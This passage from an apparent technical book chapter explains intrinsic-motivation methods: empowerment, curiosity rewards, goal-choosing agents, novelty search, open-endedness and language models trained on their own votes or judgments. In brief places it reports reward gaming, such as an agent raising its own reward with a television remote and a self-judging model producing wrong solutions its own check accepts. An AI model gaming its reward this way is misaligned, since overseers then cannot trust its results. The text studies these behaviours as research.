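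| Position | Possible results of one step | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Open square | 5 | log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits |
| Beside a wall | 4 | log₂ 4 = 2 bits |
| Corner | 3 | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits |

Taking the maximum matters in the corner, because choosing each of the five actions equally often would make I only 1.37 bits. Two of the moves run into walls, so the agent would stay put 60% of the time. To reach the maximum of 1.58 bits, it has to make each of the three results equally likely.

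Empowerment rises when it is calculated over more steps. In n steps on an open grid, the agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 squares, which gives 3.70 bits for two steps and 5.93 for five. In a maze, squares with high empowerment over several steps also tend to be those from which the agent can reach the rest of the maze most quickly, although nobody programmed it to look for such places.

An agent that maximises empowerment gains nothing from watching static. Its actions don't affect the pixels, so the television room offers 0 bits however unpredictable the screen is. A piano with 88 keys offers log₂ 88, or 6.46 bits, for a single keystroke. But it offers the same amount after the agent has learned every note, and whether or not the agent ever plays, so the agent could stay at the keyboard without touching it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) accept this limitation in *Empowerment*. They describe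 empowerment as a measure of preparedness, like owning a corkscrew without having a bottle to open, and say that it is not designed to make an agent explore.

Empowerment counts only effects that the agent can sense. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on the grid that the agent could push. When the agent's sensor registered the box, its five-step empowerment rose from 5.93 to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because it could bring about more combinations of its own position and the box's. When the sensor did not register the box, the box made no difference. In another paper, *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv consider an animal that lives in total darkness and can produce a flash that it sees. The flash counts as control even if it is useless. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), the formula includes a separate term for the sensor, which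 selects the parts of the future that the agent is to control. Someone has to specify that term and decide how many steps ahead the agent should look.

Calculating empowerment exactly is rarely practical. An agent with only five actions has 9.8 million possible ten-step sequences. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) calls the calculation "notoriously expensive" and uses an approximation. An agent can also misjudge its own control, so *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes the control an agent has from the control it believes it has. An agent that believes a disconnected lever works will overestimate its empowerment in the room with the lever.

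An agent can also apply the formula to someone else. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) calculates the empowerment of a person who shares a space with a robot, treating the robot's behaviour as part of the person's surroundings. A designer could therefore use nearly the same mathematics to reward a robot for keeping its own options open or for keeping someone else's open.

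### Curiosity rewards for language models

Developers have recently added curiosity rewards to the training of language models, mainly because a model that has found one successful way to answer tends to stop trying others. *CDE* (2025), short for "curiosity-driven exploration", gives a model a bonus for answers whose tokens the model itself gave low probabilities. It measures this by *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy loss from the second section. An answer has a perplexity of 2 if the model gave every token a probability of 0.5, and 10 if it gave every token 0.1. A model that always works out 17 × 24 as 340 + 68 might therefore earn a bonus for using 480 − 72 instead.

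Nonsense also has high perplexity, so the developers cap the bonus at a fraction of the task reward. This keeps the model from doing well by producing strange, wrong answers. *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) describes a second signal in the same method, based on how much several estimates of an answer's value disagree. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) adds a curiosity reward for improbable reasoning steps, with a penalty to stop a few very unlikely tokens from dominating it.

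*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, 2026) objects to calling a perplexity bonus curiosity. It argues that a curious agent predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions, chooses actions it expects to learn from, and keeps what it has learned. A perplexity bonus measures only how unusual the model's own output is. An agent studying a new material could propose a hundred varied experiments without knowing which one would teach it the most.

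The paper argues a position, reports no experiments, and acknowledges that varied answers are useful. The objection may not matter much for a multiplication question, because the model has no environment to investigate beyond the program that checks its answer. It matters more for agents that do research. Amayuelas and colleagues point to a few systems that come closer to their definition. WorldLLM keeps a list of plain-language hypotheses about how a simulated world works, and acts to test them. Prediction error was its best reward, while learning progress did worse because it was hard to estimate. AutoDiscovery asks a language model how strongly it believes a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, and rewards large changes of belief.

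People still decide what these systems investigate. In WorldLLM they specify the kinds of hypotheses the system can consider, and in AutoDiscovery they supply the datasets. Amayuelas and colleagues think open-ended curiosity also requires a system to choose what to investigate, and they know of no system that meets all their requirements.

### Does an internal reward belong to the agent?

An agent with an intrinsic reward computes its own reward in places where nobody has defined a task or is keeping score, while Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot depends on something that counts cans. In terms of the four roles from the first section, the agent judges its own results. But a programmer set the standard by choosing the formula, the features and the number of steps to look ahead. If the programmer reversed the sign of the prediction error, the same agent would go to the bare room and stay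 there.

An agent that judges its own results is also open to Russell and Norvig's worry about self-delusion. If it has a remote control for a noisy television, it can raise its own reward at any time without learning anything. This meets the standard without changing it, but defeats the standard's purpose. People, rather than the agent, noticed this fault and changed the formula to reward learning progress, which makes the reward harder to exploit in this way.

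Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, give a reason not to dismiss an agent's reward just because it came from elsewhere: all of an animal's reward signals are internal, and evolution built the machinery that produces them. Food comes from the environment, but the animal's nervous system produces the reward signal, which also depends on how hungry the animal is. Textbook diagrams instead show the reward itself arriving from the environment. The machinery behind both curiosity and hunger is inside the animal, so its location can't distinguish the two.

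They also cite evidence that curiosity is inherited. Monkeys will work for hours on mechanical puzzles without any other reward, and hungry rats will sometimes explore a new place before eating, or cross an electrified grid to reach it. Children explore very soon after birth, when they have had little chance to learn to like it. This is evidence against the view, once held by some psychologists, that animals learn to like exploring because it has led to food. Exploration also remains attractive by itself, whereas a learned reward loses its attraction unless the original reward keeps following it.

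So a programmer's choice of formula doesn't settle whether the curiosity is the agent's own, just as breeders' choices didn't settle whether the broiler chicken's appetite was its own. But if every reward signal is internal, an internal signal isn't evidence that the agent is independent either.

The reversal test from the discussion of Cisek gives a less clear result for curiosity than for hunger. A rat with reversed curiosity would avoid every new place, which might be fatal in the wild but would hardly matter in a cage with a full food bowl. Singh and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion, that rewards differ by degree in how directly the behaviour they encourage leads to evolutionary success. The agent in the three rooms is at the far end of this scale. It runs equally well whichever room it prefers, so its own continued existence does not make one formula better for it than another.

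### Putting a curious agent to work

Most researchers who use intrinsic rewards don't want the agent to be independent. They want it to find the extrinsic reward, and they simply add the two:

r = r(task) + β × r(intrinsic)

In the nine-room maze without the television, agents rewarded only at the goal never found it. Agents also rewarded for prediction error typically learned to reach it every time. Burda and colleagues also tried an untuned β of 0.01 on five Atari games with rare rewards, and scores improved in four.

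The number β sets how much the agent values knowledge relative to its task. Suppose the can-collecting robot earns 1 for each can, and an unfamiliar corridor would give it a prediction error of 5. With β set to 0.01, exploring the corridor adds only 0.05 to its reward, so the robot will go there only if it has no cans to collect. With β set to 1, exploring adds 5, so the robot will leave four cans on the floor to do it. The robot can't learn from its own experience which value of β is right. Amayuelas and colleagues consider this balance an open problem for language-model agents, whose possible actions are far more varied.

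An agent trained on curiosity alone may acquire skills without using them as people intended. In the 2018 study, a simulated four-legged robot learned something like walking. The standard task rewards progress along a track, but the curious robot was free to go in any direction. On Montezuma's Revenge, a novelty agent that never received the game score found up to 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level, and four of five runs reached a best score of 6,700. The scores did not stay high, because the agent had picked up keys and opened doors to reach new rooms and had no reason to keep doing so once this became routine.

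Skills can carry over to new situations. Agents that had explored the first level of Super Mario Bros. out of curiosity had a head start in exploring the second. The advantage was weaker on the third level, which has a night-time colour scheme, and agents with random features had no advantage on that level. The test measured only exploration, so it did not show how well the agents would do an assigned task.

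Some tasks require an agent to give up novelty now for something better later. To finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, a player must get through two locked doors at the end. The level has four keys and six doors. Any key fits any door, but each key works only once, so the player has to leave two easier doors shut, even though opening them would bring points immediately. Even with both rewards, the novelty agent rarely stumbled on this plan. Burda and colleagues conclude that their method handles short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not plans that coordinate decisions over a long time.

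Learning progress has a different weakness as a reward, because it runs out in a small world. In a simple test with pictures of digits, the reward that Hou and colleagues designed fell to about zero after roughly 150 steps, for both predictable and random pictures. It should fall, because the agent had nothing more to learn. But a can-collecting robot trained only on learning progress would eventually learn everything it could about the office and then have no reason to pick up a can.

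## Agents that choose their own goals

A curious agent earns reward for whatever it learns, without aiming for a particular outcome. Some researchers instead build agents that choose a target, such as moving a box to the far side of a table, practise until they can reach it, and then choose another. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) call such agents *autotelic*, from the Greek words for "self" and "end", in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*.

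Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair, g = (z, R), where z is a compact description of the goal, such as the coordinates where a box should be, and R is a function that measures progress towards it. They call a system autotelic if it chooses among goals itself, even if people supplied the goals and the test of achievement. An autotelic agent has four parts: a space of possible goals, a rule for choosing among them, a test of achievement, and a *policy*, which turns the current situation and the chosen goal into the next action.

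### One attempt with a robot arm

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, trained a simulated robot arm with seven joints to push a box around a table, among other tasks. Their program drew the target positions at random. If one counts the drawing of targets as part of the agent, the arm is a simple autotelic agent, and its training repeats the following cycle (the distances here are invented):

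1. The agent observes where the arm and the box are.
2. Its choosing rule picks a goal, say the box 40 cm straight ahead.
3. The policy makes ten movements. The box slides off course and stops 28 cm ahead and 9 cm to the left, which is 15 cm from the target.
4. The test gives −1 for each movement that leaves the box more than 5 cm from the target, and 0 for any other. The attempt scores −10.
5. The training program stores the attempt twice, once as it happened and once with the goal changed to the place where the box stopped. If the last two movements left the box within 5 cm of that place, the second copy scores −8.
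6. The program uses both copies to adjust the policy, and the cycle starts again.

The change of goal in step 5 is called *relabelling*. Without it the agent would learn very little, because every failure scores −10, however close the box came to the goal. Relabelling works because the agent's goal doesn't affect the physics of the box, so a record of a failed push is also an accurate record of how to move the box to where it ended up. Since the policy takes the goal as an input, practice at reaching one place also helps the agent reach others nearby.

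Andrychowicz and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a row of switches. The agent could flip one switch at a time and received a reward of −1 at each step until the row matched a target pattern. Without relabelling, it solved the puzzle for at most 13 switches (8,192 possible patterns), but with relabelling it easily solved it for 50 (about 10¹⁵ patterns).

Relabelling turns a failure into a success, but the new label is accurate because it records only that these movements took the box to this place. The agent also keeps the original record, in which the attempt failed, and the researchers still judge the agent by the original targets. Relabelling therefore differs from the self-delusion that worried Russell and Norvig, though it may look similar.

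*Improved Learning of Robot Manipulation Tasks via Tactile Intrinsic Motivation* (2021) points out that the method does little until the arm first moves the box. Until then, the box ends every attempt where it began, and the relabelled copies reward the agent for leaving it there. Andrychowicz and colleagues had trouble getting learning started on a task where the arm had to lift the box, so they began half the training attempts with the box already in the gripper.

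### Who supplied each part

| Part | In the box-pushing arm | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Space of possible goals | Positions of the box | The researchers |
| Rule for choosing | A random draw | The researchers wrote the rule, and the program applies it |
| Test of achievement | Whether the box is close enough to the target | The researchers |
| Policy | A network that turns situation and goal into a movement | The agent, by learning |

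The goal space strongly affects which outcomes can count as success or failure for the agent. The simulator records the box's rotation and position, but the researchers defined goals by position only. If the arm flips the box upside down without changing its position, the agent has neither succeeded nor failed.

Other systems learn to describe goals, and some also learn to test whether they have achieved them. One approach is to train a network on camera images the agent has already seen, then use it to generate new images as goals. Colas and colleagues classify 27 systems. In 12, people define both the goal descriptions and the test of achievement. Nine learn the descriptions but use a test that people defined. Only six learn both, and even then researchers choose what the learned test should measure. In two of those six, the test estimates how many steps separate the current image from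 the target image.

An agent that draws its goals from experience also can't aim at anything very different from what it has seen. A system called IMAGINE avoids this limit by learning from descriptions of what it has done, finding patterns in them and recombining the words into new goals. After learning "grasp the blue plant" and "grow the red plant", it can set itself the goal of growing the blue plant before anyone has described doing that. But people still supply the words and the assumption that colours and plants are worth describing.

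Choosing goals at random wastes time on those that are trivial or impossible. One remedy is to prefer goals that the agent reaches some of the time. This can fail when the outcome depends on luck, because the goal will always look moderately difficult, as when a fan blows the box off the table in half of all attempts. Many systems therefore choose goals by learning progress, measured as improvement in reaching a goal instead of improvement in prediction.

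It can be unclear whether the agent or its designer is choosing the goals. Agent57, a system that plays Atari games, has a mechanism that sets the balance between curiosity and the game score before each training episode. Its designers presented this mechanism as a way of adjusting the reward, separate from the agent. Colas and colleagues point out that if the mechanism is counted as part of the agent, Agent57 is autotelic, meaning that it chooses its own goals. The program runs identically under both descriptions, so being autotelic in this sense shows little about how independent an agent is.

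Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, argue that goals summarise a lower-level source of desire, such as a reward, which an agent must have before it can have goals. An arm could arrange a table in countless ways, but only the wanted arrangements are goals. A teacher could name the goals, but then they would come from outside. Unlabelled data cannot supply them, because statistics about what happens don't determine which outcomes are wanted. Rolf and Asada prove that any reward function can be written as a distance between a goal and the outcome of an action, plus terms that depend only on the situation or only on the action. In one experiment, giving an agent a reward for visually striking things was enough for it to form its own goals, which were objects to reach for.

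### Skills without a task

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, tried to produce skills without describing any goals. At the start of each attempt, their program draws a skill number z at random and gives it to the policy. A second network, the classifier, sees the states the agent passes through and guesses the number. In each state s, the agent receives

r = ln q(z | s) − ln p(z)

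where q is the probability the classifier gives to the correct number and p is the chance of drawing it. With four skills, p is 0.25. The agent gets 0 if the classifier can only guess, 1.28 if it gives the correct number a probability of 0.9, and at most 1.39. The agent and the classifier help each other, because both do well when each skill leads to states that the others avoid.

A simulated two-legged runner trained this way learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A four-legged one learned to jump and walk along many kinds of curves, though never in a straight line. On several standard tests, one of the learned skills solved the task even though the agent had never received the task's reward.

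Falling over is among these skills because it is easy to recognise. The classifier doesn't need a skill to be useful, or even very different from the others. On a grid, an agent with two skills could sit in one corner for the first and in another corner for the second, and the classifier would never be wrong. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore also reward each skill for acting as randomly as it can. The full objective is

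F = H(Z) − H(Z | S) + H(A | S, Z)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about which skill the program will draw, and the researchers keep it at its maximum by making every skill equally likely. H(Z | S) is the uncertainty that remains once the state is known, so a good classifier makes it small. H(A | S, Z) measures how randomly each skill acts. Random movement soon makes an agent wander, so two skills can remain distinguishable only if they keep to separate regions.

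This spreads the skills out but does not determine which skills the system learns. On a large square grid, one skill for the top half and one for the bottom half is an almost perfect solution. Dividing the grid into left and right halves scores exactly the same, just as colour and shape were equally good ways to group the four cards. A person who has a use for the skills can choose between such solutions. For a task in which the four-legged robot had to visit a series of places, Eysenbach and colleagues let the classifier see only the robot's centre of mass, so the skills had to differ in where they took the robot. This improved performance, which did not surprise them because they had added supervision.

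The term ln p(z), which the designers set and the agent can't change, affects whether the agent tries to prolong an attempt or end it. With four equally likely skills, the term is always −1.39. Subtracting it keeps the reward from going below zero as long as the classifier does better than chance, so the agent gains by prolonging the attempt. Without the term, a state that the classifier recognises with probability 0.9 would earn −0.11 instead of 1.28, and the agent would do best to end the attempt as soon as possible. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest removing the term for tasks where a quick end is desirable.

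### Novelty search in a maze

In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, Lehman and Stanley (2008) proposed rewarding an evolutionary search only for finding something new. In their best-known test, a neural network steers a simulated robot through a maze. The search keeps the more successful networks and makes slightly altered copies of them.

If success means getting closer to the exit, a maze can easily defeat the search. The hard version has a dead end just beside the exit. Robots that enter it score well, so the search fills up with their descendants, and a robot that turns back towards the right path scores worse. Lehman and Stanley call such an objective *deceptive*. *Novelty search* ignores the distance to the exit and rewards a robot for doing something unlike what earlier robots did. *NOVELEAT*, which combines novelty search with search for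 an objective, gives the usual measure:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

The sum runs over the k earlier behaviours μᵢ that are most similar to x. With k set to 3, a robot that stops 2, 3 and 4 metres from where its three nearest predecessors did scores 3. A robot in the crowded dead end, 10, 20 and 30 cm from its nearest predecessors, scores 0.2. Once the dead end is full, a robot scores higher by exploring another corridor.

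*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) reports that novelty search significantly outperformed search for the objective, both in the maze and in a task where a two-legged robot learned to walk. In the hard maze, robots bred for closeness to the exit tended to get stuck in the dead end. Novelty search found the exit far more reliably, even though it did not select for closeness to it.

The programmer's main contribution is the choice of "dist". In the maze experiments, it compares robots by where they get to, so looking for novelty means looking for new places, including the exit. If it compared them by how many times they turned, a robot could earn novelty by staying near the start and spinning more times than any robot before it. The outer walls also help by limiting the number of places to discover. In an open field, a robot could keep earning novelty by walking further away.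 Novelty search ignores the exit when it decides which robots to copy, but something still has to check whether a robot has reached it, so that the search can stop.

The result is therefore strong evidence that a search can work without measuring progress towards its target, but not that it can work without a standard. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (Cisneros, 2022) uses "unsupervised" only for learning with no predefined objective. Novelty search doesn't quite meet that definition, since the programmer has already decided that being far from earlier robots is better than being near them.

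Lehman and Stanley argue more broadly in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* that the harder an objective is, the less useful it is to know how close a search seems to be to reaching it. Stanley gives human intelligence as an example in Brain Inspired's *BI 086 Ken Stanley* (2020). Evolution produced it without aiming at it, and he thinks a process that had aimed at it would have failed. Nobody can rerun evolution with people as the objective, so this is an illustration more than evidence. Stanley also accepts that objectives work well for modest tasks, such as having a robot vacuum a room, and that a system cannot be both totally controlled and totally creative.

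### Systems that invent tasks

An agent in a fixed maze eventually runs out of new places to explore, so some systems also invent the environments in which their agents learn. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) discusses several. One of them, POET (2019), trains a population of agents, each on its own terrain. The program makes small random changes to the terrains and looks for challenging ones on which some agents do much better than others. From time to time it also moves agents between terrains, because a skill learned on one may be what another requires. Some of POET's agents learned to cross terrain that agents trained on it directly could not.

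But POET can only vary the features that its designers gave it. Hughes and colleagues expect it to stop producing anything new once its agents can cross every terrain those features allow. AdA, a much larger system, chose among 25 billion task variants in a simulated three-dimensional world, prioritizing those from which the agent could learn most. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited variety of the tasks and the size of the agent's network.

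A richer supply of tasks creates another problem, because most of the tasks an agent could learn are not worth learning. An agent that can stack three blocks could keep learning trivial variations, such as stacking them a centimetre to the left. OMNI, introduced in 2023, uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting. The model was trained on a large amount of human writing, so its judgments should roughly match what people find interesting. Voyager, from the same year, uses a language model to suggest what an agent should try next in the video game Minecraft, and stores each skill in a library after verifying that it works.

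The designers of these systems don't have to list the tasks in advance, and the tasks may surprise them. In terms of the four roles, the machine chooses the particular goals. OMNI's standard for choosing between tasks comes from human text, as does the standard a language model uses when it applies a written principle to two answers. OMNI's designers wanted this, since a system whose choices didn't reflect human interests would probably choose tasks that seem trivial to us, such as moving blocks a centimetre to the left. Language models can also write and solve their own problems, which raises the question of who checks the answers.

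### Open-ended for whom?

Researchers call a process *open-ended* if it keeps producing new and interesting things. Hughes and colleagues make this precise by introducing an observer, who sees what the system produces and tries to predict what will come later. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting product number T after seeing the first t products. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions, in which E stands for the average over chance:

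- *Novelty*: for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. Something harder to predict is always on its way.
- *Learnability*: for every T, and every t and t′ with t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Having seen more always makes a given product easier to predict.

Suppose POET turns out one obstacle course after another, and a person tries to predict them:

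| Courses seen so far | Error on course 4 | Error on course 5 | Error on course 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The errors grow along each row, which shows novelty, and shrink down each column, which shows learnability. The noisy television from the previous section is not novel in this sense, because once the observer has learned that the pixels are random, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels is not learnable, because the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

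Hughes and colleagues define interest through the observer's error measure rather than as a separate condition, so whatever the observer tries to predict counts as interesting. A research student reading another laboratory's papers, for example, will try to anticipate the methods and ignore the font. The same system can therefore be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Aircraft designs may be open-ended for an engineering student, but a mouse could not learn from them and a sufficiently advanced alien would find nothing new in them. Successive versions of AlphaGo, which learned the board game Go largely by playing against itself, kept surprising expert players, who also improved by studying it, but would never have surprised someone who already knew the perfect strategy.

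The observer in this definition watches the system but cannot intervene, so it isn't a supervisor, and the system would produce the same things if nobody were looking. Hughes and colleagues intend the definition to cover biological evolution, which ran for billions of years before anyone could try to predict it.

When people want a system to be open-ended for *them*, they bring back a supervisor. Hughes and colleagues regard human observers as the most important, partly because people cannot oversee a system whose products they no longer understand. Designers can keep a system interesting to people by building in what Hughes and colleagues call a *proxy observer*, which steers the system towards things the human observer would find new and learnable. OMNI uses a language model for this. The model applies a standard because, unlike a spectator, it affects what the system learns next.

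Colas and colleagues have a more practical reason for wanting human observers. An agent that chooses its own goals is hard to evaluate. Researchers can test it on goals they have held back, but their choice of goals reflects what they consider relevant. An agent that has spent months learning to balance boxes on their corners might fail a test of pushing them. Colas and colleagues would therefore like people to interact with each agent, find out what it is good at, and judge subjectively whether its skills are interesting. Researchers would use these judgments to evaluate the agent, which can learn without them.

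Hughes and colleagues say their definition allows a system to act as its own observer, in place of a person. They think AlphaGo can be seen as an example, since it played against itself and learned from what surprised it. But AlphaGo's programmers had fixed what counts as winning. Hughes and colleagues also require every observer's error measure to be fixed in advance, without any knowledge of the system. Otherwise an observer could ignore the system's output, invent things that the observer found new and learnable, and declare the system open-ended. A system that observes itself can hardly choose an error measure without knowing anything about itself, so the measure would have to come from a designer or an earlier selection process.

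## Language models that grade their own answers

Rafiee and Sutton hold that a language model cannot evaluate its own outputs without external signals. Researchers have tested something close to this claim through *self-training*, in which a model is trained further on signals derived from its own outputs. This works mostly like rewarding a model for correct answers, except that nobody stores the correct answer. If a model has worked out 17 × 24 several times, the reward must come from its own judgment of each attempt, from how well the attempts agree, or from how confident it was. In some systems, the model also writes the questions.

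### The model as judge

The most direct method is to ask the model for a grade. Weizhe Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models in 2024. The model writes several answers to a request, then uses a scoring guide to mark each one out of five. The training program pairs a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one and makes the model more likely to produce the higher-scoring one. The updated model then writes and marks the next batch. People wrote the scoring guide, so the model applies a standard it did not set.

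Yuan and colleagues worked with open-ended requests, where it is hard to tell whether the answers are improving or only matching the judge's preferences more closely. Later researchers turned to mathematics because they could hide the correct answers during training and use them afterwards to check the model's grades.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tried self-judging on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 79 from 3, 4 and 25 (25 × 3 + 4). Two small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series each wrote solutions to 4,000 puzzles and then, in response to a separate prompt, judged whether each solution was correct. Each yes earned a reward. Around step 200 the verdicts became less accurate, apparently because the model was finding wrong solutions that its own check accepted.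 The verdicts later became more accurate again, and the share of correct solutions rose throughout. In a version of the smaller model already trained to follow instructions, that share rose from above 60% to above 80%.

Without the instruction training, the smaller model improved with one wording of the checking prompt but not with another. So the researchers still influenced the evaluation by wording the prompt, even though they supplied no verdicts.

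### Five votes between two answers

Most recent work uses agreement instead of an explicit verdict. The steps are simple:

1. The model answers the same question many times.
2. A program extracts the final answers and finds the most common one.
3. Each attempt that ends in the most common answer earns 1, and every other attempt earns 0.
4. The training program adjusts the model as if the most common answer were the correct one.

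Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model tries it five times, with a probability p of being right each time. The majority is right if at least three attempts are. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the general formula, which for five attempts comes to

P(majority right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If each of five independent attempts has a 0.6 chance of being right, the chance that most of them are right is 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078, or about 68%. If each has a 0.4 chance, it is about 32%. Majority voting therefore helps a model that is usually right and hurts one that is usually wrong, and more votes increase both effects. With 65 attempts, the two figures are about 95% and 5%.

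The probability p applies to a single question, not to a whole test. Voting can greatly improve the score of a model that gets 60% because it is right 60% of the time on every question. It doesn't help if the model always solves the same 60% of questions and never the rest, because its votes are unanimous.

Training on the votes strengthens whichever answer is already ahead. He and colleagues start from the usual training objective, in which a penalty of strength β discourages the model from changing too much. If p is now the probability of the answer that won the vote, the best achievable model after one round gives that answer the probability

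p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This multiplies the odds of the winning answer by e^(1/β). With β set to 1.44, the odds double in each round:

| Round | Chance of the right answer, if it leads at the start | Chance of the right answer, if it trails at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 86% | 14% |
| 3 | 92% | 8% |
| 4 | 96% | 4% |

A real update moves the model only part of the way towards this optimum, but He and colleagues prove that if the same answer keeps winning and every update makes it more likely, its probability approaches 1. They call this *sharpening*, since training concentrates probability on the answer that was already most likely.

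With only five attempts, the model's most likely answer can lose the vote by chance. A model that is right 60% of the time has a 32% chance of rewarding the wrong answer in the first round. In the example above, this would cut the odds of the right answer from 1.5 to 0.75, making the wrong answer more likely.

In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate this sampling error from the error that remains when the model's most probable answer is wrong. Their method can reduce the harm from sampling error by updating more cautiously where the vote is unreliable, and it matched or beat the best earlier method in 24 of 30 tests. They conclude that the other error generally can't be identified without external supervision, since a larger sample only makes the wrong answer look more secure. *Tool Verification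 for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes popular wrong answers that gain votes from round to round, and a method that corrects them by checking answers with an outside tool.

### Training on an exam without the answers

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, short for "test-time reinforcement learning", trained models on the questions of the very tests they would take, without the answers. For each question the model made 64 attempts, which determined the winning answer, and the program used 32 of them for training. The tests were AIME 2024 and AMC, two sets of American competition problems; MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems; and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The figures are percentages of correct answers before and after training:

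| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

As a control, Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with the true answers. The model that learned from its own votes scored nearly as well. Training on one test also raised scores on the others, so the model had learned more than which answers to give to particular questions.

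A model can surpass the accuracy of its original majority vote, even though the vote is all it learns from. After training, a single attempt by Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right more often than the majority vote of 64 attempts had been before.

Zuo and colleagues attribute part of this to what they call a "lucky hit". On AIME 2024, the initial vote picked the right answer for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Suppose ten attempts at 17 × 24 give 398 twice, 408 once and seven other numbers once each. The program wrongly rewards the two attempts that gave 398 and wrongly gives nothing to the one that gave 408. But it correctly gives nothing to the other seven, so seven of the ten rewards are correct.

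The 92% figure does not explain why the model improved. The update still makes 398 more likely and 408 less likely, and a grader that marked every attempt wrong would have been right nine times out of ten. On AIME 2024, where about 13% of the model's answers were correct at the start, such a grader would have been right about 87% of the time without teaching the model anything.

### How a model can learn from wrong votes

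*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers a better explanation. A training program adds up the changes suggested by a whole batch of questions and applies the total to one shared set of numbers inside the model. In batches of practical size, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that question, so it hardly mattered whether its own vote was right. The effect of training depended instead on whether the errors in the batch pushed the model in a common direction.

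Suppose one vote is wrong because the model dropped a minus sign, another because it misread a triangle, and a third because it forgot to carry. Training on these votes changes the model in unrelated ways, and the changes largely cancel. The correct votes change it in more similar ways, perhaps because they all favour careful working. If the batch becomes four times as large, their shared effect grows about fourfold, while the combined effect of the unrelated errors only doubles.

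Wilson and colleagues measured how a model would change if the same attempts were graded by votes or by true answers. On all five models they tested, the two changes pointed in the same direction once the researchers corrected for the limited number of questions. In one model's first training batch, the vote was wrong on 76 questions, but the whole update was still estimated to make the right answer more likely on 82% of them. The researchers also reversed some of the true rewards. Reversing 30% at random left the direction intact, although on average it shrinks the change to 1 − 2 × 0.3, or 0.4, of its size. Reversing the same share by a fixed rule, which marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right, ruined the direction.

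He and colleagues found a similar contrast between the effect of training on single questions and its effect on the model as a whole. When they trained a model on one question at a time, using its confidence as the reward, its answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong on only 3 of 25 questions. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its original answer. But when they trained it on questions where its favoured answer was mostly wrong, it then solved two questions that it had previously got wrong and had not been trained on. The sharpening argument describes how training affects the model's answer to the question it is trained on, but the same training can also strengthen a habit that helps with other questions.

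Wilson and colleagues' result applies to each update, not to a whole training run. In their tests, models trained with true answers still performed better at the end of training. They expect votes to fail where many errors share a source, such as a widespread misconception.

### Confidence as a reward

Voting needs answers that a program can compare, which rules out essays and most programs. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, therefore reward the model for being confident at each token. Their method, Intuitor, uses a measure called *self-certainty*:

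self-certainty = −(1/(T·V)) Σₜ Σⱼ ln( V · pₜ(j) )

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, V is the number in the model's vocabulary, and pₜ(j) is the probability the model gives token j at position t. If the vocabulary has two tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, its self-certainty is 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.51, and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 1.61. The result is the same whichever token the model prefers, so it does not depend on which one is right. Self-certainty can help only if the model tends to be more confident when it is correct.

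Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems with three different rewards. GSM8K consists of school-level word problems, and the last two columns are programming tests:

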